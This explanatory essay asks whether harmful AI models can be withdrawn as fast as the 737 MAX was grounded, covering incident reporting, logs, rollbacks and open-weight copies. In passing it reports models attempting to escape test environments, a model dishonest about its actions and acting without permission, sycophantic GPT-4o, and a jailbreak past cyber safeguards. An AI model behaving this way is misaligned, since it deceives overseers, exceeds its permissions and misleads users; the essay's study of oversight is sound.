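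Shorter deadlines would do little about the delays in the Anthropic cases. Under a limit of 15 days from discovery, Anthropic could have missed the Philadelphia tip for 81 days without breaking the rule, and a tip that hurt nobody would not have triggered most of these duties. Deadlines are rarely the problem in aviation, because the time limit starts as soon as a plane crashes. Aviation's system works less well for events that end safely, such as the flight of 28 October 2018.

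Regulators also need to see reports from different places together. In Europe, national authorities must pass serious incidents to the Commission immediately. The EU's AI Office will also receive some reports directly, where one company or group makes both the model and the product built on it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help officials connect a failure in Spain with one in Poland if both reports name the underlying model. California's reporting portal accepts submissions from the public as well as from developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so a hospital could use it without waiting for the developer. But the portal is for critical safety incidents, not ordinary mistakes.

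### Logs, repeat tests and millions of users

Developers may well be able to spot a faulty AI model faster than regulators recognised the fault in MCAS. The provider of a hosted model can record every question and answer, and can search those logs without having to retrieve them first. Investigators of the MAX crashes had to recover the flight recorders from a seabed and a crater. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how the company widened its search after the first three incidents. No aviation authority could examine that many flights in such detail.

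Developers can also repeat an event and change one detail at a time. Anthropic had wrongly told its models that the security tests took place in a simulation, which might have explained their behaviour. Staff edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic found that the model still attacked, so the misunderstanding could not be the whole explanation. After the Ethiopian crash, investigators could test other pilots in a simulator, but they could not repeat the flight with the same crew and a clearer checklist.

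Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts events into categories) that now monitors tests as they happen. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action and alerts a person. For faults with such a recognisable pattern, the delay in noticing them could shrink from months to seconds.

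A wrong dose has no such pattern. It differs from the correct dose only in the number, so a program can flag it only if it has a reliable source for the correct one. A flight recorder captures both the command MCAS gave and how the aircraft then moved, but an AI provider's log usually ends with the model's answer. The record of what happened to the patient is at the hospital. Someone has to combine the two, and privacy rules may make that difficult.

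The law also protects flight recorders better than AI providers' logs. Airliners must carry recorders, and independent investigators read them. A provider normally controls its logs and may delete them, sometimes because customers insist on it. If it deleted conversations after 30 days, it would have no record of an error that took 81 days to surface. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, generally for at least six months, but the EU has postponed those rules along with the others. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no logs of how people use it.

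Having many users can make up for some of this, depending on how many of them notice an error and report it. Suppose a model gives 100 million answers a day, a fault causes errors in 1 in 100,000 of them, and the provider investigates after five reports of the same problem. The model then makes 1,000 such errors a day.

| Errors that someone reports | Time until the fifth report | Errors by then |
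|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 hours | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 days | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 days | 50,000 |

These figures are only an illustration, and they assume that staff notice the five reports among other complaints and recognise that they describe the same fault. With ten times as many users, the fifth report would arrive in a tenth of the time, but just as many people would have received a wrong answer by then.

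Users would probably report garbled text or a broken program within hours. They are much less likely to report a plausible wrong answer, since most of them asked because they did not know the answer. Developers and large customers can look for such faults without waiting for complaints by regularly testing each version of a model on questions whose answers they already know. A hospital could do this for the hundred drugs it prescribes most, but it would miss mistakes about other drugs.

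## Switching off a deployed AI model

Once someone has traced a harmful mistake to a particular model, how fast the model can be withdrawn depends mainly on who holds its weights. A developer that keeps the weights only on its own computers can shut the model off within hours, whereas regulators and airlines needed eight days to ground the MAX. If customers have their own copies, the developer has to persuade each of them to stop using the model, and it may not know who they are.

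| Form of deployment | Who can stop it | How | Likely time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chat product | The developer | Change the model's instructions, switch to another version, or refuse requests | Hours to a day | Access to the same model through other products |
| Hosted model inside other firms' products | The developer, a cloud company or the product's maker | Refuse requests, or send them to another model | Hours | Service on any cloud that has not yet acted |
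| Copies on customers' servers or devices | The customer, and sometimes the supplier | Delete the model or install an update | Days to months | Machines that are offline or that nobody updates |
| Open-weight model | Each person who runs a copy | Delete it | No definite end | Every downloaded copy and every model derived from one |

### Rolling back a chat product

When a user sends a question to a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, software on the developer's servers adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, and sends everything to a model. The developer can change the product's behaviour by rewriting those instructions or by sending conversations to a model with different weights. Rewriting the instructions is quicker, but the faulty model stays in use.

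In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users, flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and they changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

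OpenAI therefore reduced the problem on the day it recognised it and removed it about two days later, without interrupting service. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly users at 500 million. Like the FAA's directive of November 2018, the new system prompt was a quick, partial measure used while a better one was prepared. But it did not depend on users recognising a problem and responding correctly.

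The rollback was easy because the previous version had been out of use for only a few days and OpenAI knew how it behaved. Airlines could not return to an earlier version of the MAX without MCAS, because the plane had carried the system since its first passenger flight. An AI developer would face a similar problem if it found a fault that had been in its models for a year. Every version it could restore might have the same fault or be much less capable.

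### Why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, partly to spare users from choosing between models. According to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), several older models would disappear as soon as an account received GPT-5. There was no notice period, and existing conversations moved automatically to the closest GPT-5 equivalent.

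The switch worked technically, but users objected, and within about a day OpenAI agreed to bring the old model back for some of them. On 8 August Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. Free users had to stay with GPT-5. Some people wanted the old model for creative work, and one wrote on Reddit that it had helped them through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Altman conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work.

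OpenAI had acknowledged the week before that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of the people the model was harming may therefore have been among those who most wanted to keep it. A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons can't treat complaints as evidence that the withdrawal was wrong, although complaints from paying customers will be hard to ignore.

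OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the date. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). That share of the 700 million weekly users Willison reports for August 2025 would be about 700,000 people.

Even after this, other companies' software could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people preparing their own replacements before the deadline. None of this interfered with OpenAI's aim of concentrating on newer models. If the company had been removing a dangerous fault, it would have had to close the API as well.

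### A hosted model inside other firms' products

A developer can stop a model that other firms have built into their products by refusing the requests those products send. It does not need to know who the final users are. But some firms buy access through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which also has to act. A product whose requests are refused will stop working unless its maker has arranged a substitute.

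The best-documented case began with a security concern. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organisations. They were the same model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to the US Treasury Secretary, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

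The times below are US Eastern and come from Anthropic, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and copies of companies' service notices. The times in the notices appear to be in UTC and are converted here.

| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written export-control directive |
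| 12 June, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable |
| 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify, a web-hosting company, reports that its customers' requests to Fable are failing |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos again |
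| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable to users worldwide |

Anthropic withdrew its most powerful models less than five hours after the written order and nine hours after the first demand. The engineering probably took less time, since the company spent part of the afternoon and evening arguing with officials. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), which reproduces the AWS notice, shows that AWS announced its part in the withdrawal 36 minutes after Anthropic announced its own.

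Firms further down the chain found out at different times. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify posted its first notice more than seven hours after Anthropic's and closed the incident on 15 June. Fable was still unavailable then, so Netlify had presumably finished dealing with the consequences for its customers. When a request fails, the customer at least knows that something has changed. When ChatGPT moved conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, service continued, but with a model that behaved differently. An automatic switch is usually better for a casual conversation, but a hospital might prefer an error message to advice from a model its staff had never tested.

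The directive barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled them for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company could not leave them available to all of its own employees. A developer trying to withdraw a model from medical use would have a similar problem if it did not know which customers were clinics.

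The benefit of the withdrawal is doubtful. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed disproportionate. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the withdrawal did little good. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

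The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model in an evening, but weaker evidence that officials will choose the right one. It concerned deliberate misuse rather than a mistake, but a developer could switch off a model that recommended wrong doses in the same way.

### Copies on customers' own machines

Some organisations run a model on their own servers, often to keep confidential data in-house, and some phones and other devices contain smaller models that work without a connection. The supplier cannot stop these models by refusing requests, because it does not receive any. It has to send an update that removes or replaces the model, or ask the customer to do so.

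Every 737 MAX carried its own copy of MCAS, but regulators could ground the aircraft without changing the software. A hospital that runs its own copy of an AI model doesn't need anyone's permission to operate the server, so regulators couldn't stop the model in the same way.

The time an update takes depends on the slowest machines. Suppose a supplier has a million devices in use and, each day, 10% of those still running the faulty model install the update. About 480,000 would still have the fault after a week, and about 42,000 after 30 days. In practice, the remaining devices would probably take longer to update than this, because those still faulty after a month are more likely to be switched off, disconnected or forgotten.

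Suppliers can prepare for this before they deliver a model. They can keep a list of customers and versions, require devices to check regularly that their model is still approved, or sell licences that expire unless renewed. Each of these gives the supplier more control, but a device that stops working when it can't reach the supplier is a poor choice for an ambulance or a remote clinic.

### Weights that anyone can download

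Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. If it discovered a serious fault in December, it could correct the version on its own service, take down the original files and publish corrected ones, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Anyone who has the files can run them without an internet connection, pass them on, or train a modified version and give it another name.

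A licence does not solve this. Moonshot could tell users to stop, but it would first have to find them, and copies of the model, unlike aircraft, are not registered. It would also have no technical way to check whether users had stopped.

Removing the files would still reduce the harm. The largest open-weight models need several expensive specialised chips, so many people use them through hosting companies instead of running them at home. If the main hosts stopped offering a faulty version, those users would lose it as quickly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable. Private copies would remain, including some at organisations that chose an open-weight model because nobody else could see what they did with it.

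The same independence would have let a firm with its own copy of a model keep working on the evening of 12 June, whatever Anthropic or the US government decided. The firm could also keep a version it had tested for as long as it liked. Having its own copy would protect a customer from an unjustified withdrawal, but it would also stop a justified one from working.

For an open-weight model, developers therefore have to make most of the decision about withdrawal before release. OpenAI made such a decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes pressed on without asking permission. The company told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the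 bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Nobody needed a replacement because no customer had built anything on the model. If Boeing had held back the 737 MAX at the same stage, it would have prevented both crashes and the losses that followed.

### Who can order a withdrawal

A developer can withdraw its own hosted model at any time. A government has to find a legal power that applies, and the powers available in 2026 differ widely in speed and purpose.

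The US government applied export controls to Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the instrument as an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. US rules also count giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. In the letter, the department threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Mayer Brown, the government had never before applied export controls to AI models or to providing access to them.

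The letter was issued quickly partly because few people had to agree to it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He argued that Congress had not designed these powers for publicly available systems, especially those used only through an API. American courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech.

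No court had to settle these questions, because Anthropic complied first and the government lifted the controls 18 days later. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases of the most advanced models.

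Export controls would be an odd way to deal with ordinary mistakes, because they exist to protect national security. A model that gives American doctors the wrong drug doses is dangerous whether or not foreigners use it. The US Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, including one that contains AI, but it would have to act on each device separately. No US agency has a power over AI models comparable to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft type.

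The US government has other ways to apply pressure. During a dispute over military use of Claude, it had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, which removed one customer without affecting the rest. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework for advanced models is voluntary in name only. A company that fears another letter may well withdraw a model when officials ask. That could make withdrawal faster, but it would be harder for outsiders to learn why the model was withdrawn or what would justify restoring it.

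The EU's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing a system, which stops further supply, and recalling it, which also takes existing copies out of use or disables them. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company may have up to 15 working days to comply. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict the system in its own country. Other member states generally have three months to object before they must all take similar measures.

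Three weeks would be a slow first response to a fault that causes a thousand errors a day. The power will also be of limited use until the postponed rules on high-risk systems take effect, because systems will have fewer rules to break.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to directly ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would normally gather evidence and may talk to the provider before making such a request, so this procedure seems better suited to a persistent danger than to a sudden emergency.

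Neither system resembles the many national regulators that grounded the MAX. No country is known to keep a list of every product that uses a given AI model. A national regulator can tell a provider to block users in its country, but the model keeps running elsewhere. Italy's data protection authority in effect did this to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023.

Withdrawing a hosted model takes fewer regulators, since one company can stop it everywhere. On 12 June a single letter from Washington ended access in every country. The weakness is that the developer and its home government may both decline to act. With the MAX, regulators and airlines abroad had parked most of the fleet before the FAA acted. Foreign governments that distrusted an American model could ban it to protect their own residents, but those bans would not add up to a worldwide withdrawal unless the provider decided that there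 were too many for the model to be worth running.

### What people use instead

Passengers booked on a grounded MAX could usually take another aircraft. Users of a withdrawn model also need an alternative, and if it is worse, the withdrawal itself causes harm.

When Fable and Mythos went offline, Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so most customers had an obvious substitute. But the research firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on switching to Opus 4.8 automatically. It recommended that they decide which tasks an approved alternative could handle, and pause any for which lower quality, different safety behaviour or changes in how the model used other software would be unacceptable. Gartner also suggested ranking uses of the model by their importance, how independently the model acted, whether its actions could be undone, and how much the process depended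 on that model.

Switching models is difficult because companies write and test their instructions for one model. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who was discussing the possible retirement of an older model, as saying that it was impossible to prevent a new model from doing worse on some uses, and that the risk was greatest where developers had tuned their instructions to the old model's quirks. A company may therefore get worse results from a model that scores higher on every public test. It has to repeat its own tests to find out, which is hard to do quickly when a model is shut down.

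The substitute also needs enough computing capacity. According to IsDown's incident list (2026), Opus 4.8 began producing more errors than usual about 70 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension, and it had a separate 42-minute fault on 17 June. Users switching from Fable might have overloaded it the first time, but Anthropic did not give a cause, and the list shows errors on the same model earlier that week, before the suspension. The errors are still a reason to check whether a backup could handle the extra load.

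Unplanned failures give some idea of how widely the loss of one model can affect other products. *Disruption with Claude Opus 4.7* (GitHub, 2026) reports that on 8 June, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had trouble providing Claude Opus 4.7 across several products because of a problem at an outside model provider. Companies that depend on a hosted model already need a plan for such interruptions, and the same plan would help if the model were withdrawn.

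A hospital's plan for an outage may fail when a model is withdrawn because of a fault. During an outage, another model from the same developer is a sensible backup. But if the developer withdrew the first model for giving wrong doses, the backup may give the same wrong doses, and even a competitor's model is more likely to share the error than it would be by chance. The hospital would need to test the substitute on the questions that exposed the fault, and have enough pharmacists who could still check doses without any model.

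Fable's withdrawal was an easy test because the model had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have built essential work around it. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months when OpenAI first removed it, and the company reversed the decision almost at once, even though the model was still available through the API. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in that Fable's withdrawal was a government order and GPT-4o's was a commercial decision. Still, a model is probably easiest to withdraw when it is new, before people depend on it, which is also when users have had the least time to discover its faults.

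### Withdrawing a model in stages

O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which adapted emergency planning from cybersecurity and other industries, that a developer has options short of switching a model off. It could restrict particular users, limit how often people could use the model, remove some of its capabilities, or prohibit certain uses. They recommended preparing these measures, as well as a full shutdown, in advance and making sure that customers had accepted them. Their proposal excluded open-weight models, for which they considered most such restrictions unenforceable.

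Developers have since used several of these measures. Some weeks before the Fable dispute, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic complied quickly. A partial restriction also resolved the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

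If that classifier had existed on 12 June, most customers might never have lost access. Anthropic announced it 18 days later, too late to meet a 90-minute deadline. A cruder filter that temporarily redirected every request about security flaws might have met the deadline, if the company had prepared one and officials had been willing to accept it.

Partial restrictions could work better for some mistakes than for jailbreaks, because ordinary users do not try to evade the restrictions. A program that cannot spot a wrong dose can usually tell that a question is about doses. Suppose hospitals ask a model a million questions a day, 5% of them about doses. The model normally makes 100 harmful errors a day, spread evenly over all questions. A new fault adds 10 more, all involving doses. The best substitute would make 150 harmful errors on the same questions, also spread evenly.

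| Response | Harmful errors per day |
|---|---|
| Leave the faulty model running | 110 |
| Send every question to the substitute | 150 |
| Send only dose questions to the substitute | About 103 |

With these invented figures, a complete withdrawal would do more harm than the fault. If the fault added 60 errors instead of 10, a complete withdrawal would result in 150 errors and doing nothing in 160, but redirecting only the dose questions would still be best. The calculation assumes that staff know the fault is confined to doses. They may not know this on the first day, and it would then be reasonable to stop all medical use and restore it subject by subject as they learned more.

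Developers also need a rule for deciding how strongly to respond. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily attackers could use it and find it. Anthropic has promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

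The proposed scale measures how much a model would help an attacker, so it would be of little use when a model gives someone the wrong dose. A comparable scale for mistakes would have to account for how badly each error could hurt someone, how many people were receiving it, and how likely they were to notice in time. It would also need to cover how good the substitute is, which the FAA's risk formula leaves out.

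A developer can also retire a model in stages by giving some customers more time to switch. When OpenAI retired several models from ChatGPT in February 2026, it let business workspaces keep GPT-5 for six more days, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that enterprise and education customers can also turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt. Extra time suits a model that is merely out of date. If the model is dangerous, the customers who have built the most on it need the most time to switch, but it can also do the most damage among them during that time.

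## Adding up the delays and the harm

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but how much harm that prevents depends on how long the model has already been failing. A simple formula helps compare cases:

Harm before containment = failures per use × uses per day × days until withdrawal × harm per failure

A use can be a flight or a question to a model. Harm per failure is an average that includes the failures pilots or pharmacists catch in time. In the formula, only the number of days varies. The other quantities are rarely quite constant in practice, and the MAX fleet, for example, grew by more than half between the crashes. But an average is good enough for a rough comparison.

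The time from the first harm to withdrawal divides into three steps. The first is attributing the harm, which ends when someone traces it to a fault that every copy of the product shares. The second is deciding whether to withdraw the product, which ends when someone with the authority orders it out of use. The third is executing that order, which ends when the last copy is out of use.

### Where the 140 days went

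| Step | From | To | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing | Lion Air 610 crashes, 29 October 2018 | FAA directive describes the fault, 7 November | 9 | 6% |
| Deciding | 7 November | FAA grounds the MAX, 13 March 2019 | 126 | 90% |
| Executing | 13 March | The last MAX stops flying, 18 March | 5 | 4% |

Nobody died in the last five days, so an instant off switch would not have saved any of the 346 people killed. Even 4% overstates the danger in those days, because at most about seven aircraft were still flying after 13 March. They added at most 35 aircraft-days to the roughly 42,000 that the fleet had flown since the first crash.

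Identifying the fault faster would not have helped by itself either. Once the FAA had described the fault, it warned pilots, and it would presumably have done the same if it had understood the fault on the first day. The FAA was still relying on that warning when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed on day 132.

The boundary between attributing and deciding is debatable. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) reports that Boeing first focused on Lion Air's maintenance and suggested that the pilots were at fault. Gates reports that the FAA's engineers began asking detailed questions about MCAS only in early January. If attribution ended on 7 January instead of 7 November, it took 70 days and deciding took 65. Executing still took only 4% of the time.

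The other terms of the formula come from the FAA's December inputs. For the 132 days between the crashes, the formula gives an expected toll of about two deaths if 1 crew in 100 failed to cope with a malfunction and about 113 if half did, compared with an actual toll of 157.

### A visible error in a hosted model

The AI examples here use invented numbers. Suppose a hosted model does 20 million tasks a day inside other companies' software and deletes a customer's files in one task out of every million. That makes 20 deletions a day, each costing $5,000 to fix.

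Customers notice the deletions immediately and the logs show which model gave the command, so attribution takes one day. The developer then spends two days deciding whether to roll the model back, because a rollback would disrupt products that work well for almost everyone. The rollback itself takes six hours. In those 3.25 days the model deletes 65 sets of files, which costs $325,000.

As with the MAX, most of the harm happens after people know what is wrong. An instant rollback would have prevented 5 of the 65 deletions, while deciding in half a day would have prevented 30.

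### An error hidden in the normal rate

Lion Air 610 was impossible to overlook partly because airliners rarely crash. Deaths in air accidents worldwide fell from 1,844 in 1996 to 59 in 2017, according to figures the U.S. House of Representatives published after the second crash. Deaths rose to 561 in 2018, a third of them on Lion Air 610. A wrong dose is much harder to spot, because many patients get worse for other reasons.

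Suppose a hosted model advises on doses for 100,000 patients a day. A new fault makes 1 answer in 2,000 wrong, and pharmacists catch nine in ten of the wrong doses, so the fault seriously harms five patients a day. But about 100 patients a day would have had a serious drug reaction even without the fault.

The average therefore rises from 100 reactions a day to 105. For random events, the typical variation in a count is the square root of its average, so the normal daily count already varies by about 10. Over *n* days, the fault adds 5*n* reactions, while the typical variation grows only to 10√*n*. An analyst who wants the excess to be three times the typical variation before raising an alarm can expect to wait until:

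5*n* = 3 × 10√*n*, which gives *n* = 36 days

By then the fault has harmed 180 patients. In practice the normal rate also changes with the seasons and the mix of patients, which would lengthen the wait.

The calculation also assumes that one analyst sees every case. A hospital group with 1% of the patients would normally have one reaction a day, and the fault would add one every 20 days. Using only its own data, the group would need 3,600 days, or almost ten years, to reach the same level of confidence.

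Airlines faced a similar problem with rare events and responded by pooling their data. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (Higgins, 2025) describes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, labour and government organisations formed in the United States in 1997. Its members agreed not to compete on safety, and analysts now search data from ordinary flights for signs of trouble before an accident. Higgins argues that AI companies still mostly work separately and react to mistakes after they happen. One proposed remedy is a button in every AI product that would report a bad answer to both the company and a shared safety organisation.

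Such a button would work well for the deleted files but less well for the wrong doses, because the doctors don't know the answers are wrong. Hospitals would have to pool records of what happened to their patients to find that fault in 36 days.

Suppose they do, and it then takes 14 days to trace the excess to the model, five days to decide to switch it off and six hours to do so. The fault then lasts about 55 days and harms 276 patients, nearly all of them before anyone knows that the model is responsible.

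### The same error in an open-weight model

Now suppose the hospitals use an open-weight model with the same fault. The first 55 days are the same, which is an optimistic assumption because the developer may have no logs to search. Hosting companies run the model for 60% of the patients and replace it within two days. Hospitals run it on their own servers for the other 40%, and every 60 days they replace half of the remaining faulty copies.

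The hosted copies harm six more patients before they stop. The hospitals' own copies harm two patients a day at first, and that rate halves every 60 days, which adds up to about 173 patients (2 × 60 ÷ 0.69). The table shows the harm during each step.

| Case | Attributing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX: deaths after the first crash | 0 | 157 | 0 |
| Visible error, hosted model: deletions | 20 | 40 | 5 |
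| Hidden error, hosted model: patients harmed | 250 | 25 | 1 |
| Hidden error, open-weight model: patients harmed | 250 | 25 | 179 |

Executing now accounts for 39% of the harm, compared with less than 1% when the model was hosted. If the hospitals took more than about 85 days to replace half of their copies, executing would cause more harm than attributing. Some copies might also never be replaced, and for every tenth of the private copies that stayed in use, the fault would harm about 73 patients a year.

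### What kept the toll at 346

Three things limited the deaths from MCAS. A crash could kill only people on board or nearby, faulty angle-of-attack vanes appeared one at a time, and regulators grounded the fleet.

A single AI failure often does less harm than a crash. A wrong dose, for example, affects one patient. But if a model writes a security hole into code that thousands of companies use, that one mistake exposes all of them. MCAS could not hurt anyone after the last MAX landed, whereas a security hole can keep causing harm long after the model that wrote it is withdrawn. The formula leaves out this later harm.

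The MAX also had no trigger that could affect every aircraft at once. If MCAS had malfunctioned on a particular date, about 150 of the 387 aircraft might have been in the air, but only those with flaps up and autopilot off would have been in immediate danger. All copies of an AI model can fail at once if an update introduces an error, if the model mishandles a certain date, or if many assistants look up the same wrong document.

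Diagnostic Imaging reported an example from John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who was drawing lessons from the MAX for medical AI. A program that ranks scans by urgency might give the most urgent cases the highest numbers, while the hospital's software puts the lowest numbers first. The sickest patients would then go to the bottom of the list. Every hospital with the same mismatch would have its list in the wrong order from the first day.

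In the invented hospital example, suppose an update makes every dose wrong. If pharmacists still caught nine in ten, the model would harm 10,000 patients a day, and in 40 minutes it would harm as many people as the hidden fault did in 55 days. Pharmacists would probably become suspicious quickly, so attribution should be fast. But if shutting the model down took six hours, it would harm another 2,500 patients in that time. A faster off switch would therefore matter a great deal here, although it would have changed little for the MAX.

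Automated trading has already produced losses at this kind of speed. The US trading firm Knight Capital had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that on 1 August 2012 a reused setting reactivated an old function on the eighth. In about 45 minutes the system made more than four million trades and Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The fault was on one server rather than in every copy at once, but people still had almost no time to decide what to do. The firm's systems had sent 97 automated alerts before the market opened, and nobody dealt with them.

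Developers can reduce the danger from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first. If the faulty update had reached only 1% of the patients, it would have harmed 100 people a day instead of 10,000. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring evidence of safety before each wider release, and giving the power to halt a release to people independent of those who want to ship it. A staged release would not help if the model mishandles a particular date, because the fault could reach every user before that date arrives.

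The grounding probably did the most to limit the toll. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that when the second crash happened, Boeing was aiming to have the redesigned software ready by 12 April 2019. If regulators had let the fleet fly until then, the chance of a third crash in those 33 days would have been about 21%, based on the crash rate up to that point. At that rate, the same 387 aircraft flying unrepaired for the full 20 months of the grounding would have had four or five more crashes. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two crashes, and the true figure could be anywhere from less than one to about 16. A developer can do the equivalent of grounding a hosted model, but can only partly do so for an open-weight one.

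### Will AI mistakes be contained as MCAS was?

Someone who expects AI mistakes to end as the MCAS failures did has to accept five premises:

1. People will notice the harm and trace it to the model.
2. Someone who can withdraw the model will decide to do so.
3. The withdrawal will reach every copy.
4. The harm up to that point will be limited enough to recover from.
5. The MAX is a fair guide to AI mistakes in general.

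**People will notice the harm.** Investigators of a mechanical failure can usually inspect a part and reconstruct what happened. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI failures are more diffuse, and that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal. Developers can still search their logs and rerun conversations, and better institutions would help. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve the EU's reporting of AI incidents by borrowing two principles from aviation: reporting should be separate from liability, and independent authorities should investigate. These measures are useful for errors that somebody recognises, but much less so for the hidden wrong dose, because nobody knows which conversation to rerun.

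**Someone will decide to withdraw the model.** The MAX gives little support for this, since the FAA knew about the fault for four months and acted only after a second crash. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies face similar pressures. Cautious companies risk falling behind competitors, and each release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve, until those who want to wait have to prove that the product is dangerous.

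A defender can reply that companies suffer badly when they get this wrong. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of a paper on AI and aviation, cites the MAX as an example of how large the backlash can be, including fines, lost contracts and damaged reputations. Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI developers are much more aware of safety risks than Boeing or NASA were at a comparable stage. But Boeing had plenty to lose after the first crash and still did not stop the MAX. The premise is most plausible when an error is embarrassing and a good earlier version is available, as with the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and least plausible when the evidence is statistical and customers like the product.

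The assumption that a withdrawal will reach every copy is realistic for a hosted model and false for an open-weight one. In the invented example, the remaining copies still harmed 173 people after the decision to withdraw the model. Reaching every copy could reasonably be called too strict a standard, because stopping the main hosting companies would end most of the use.

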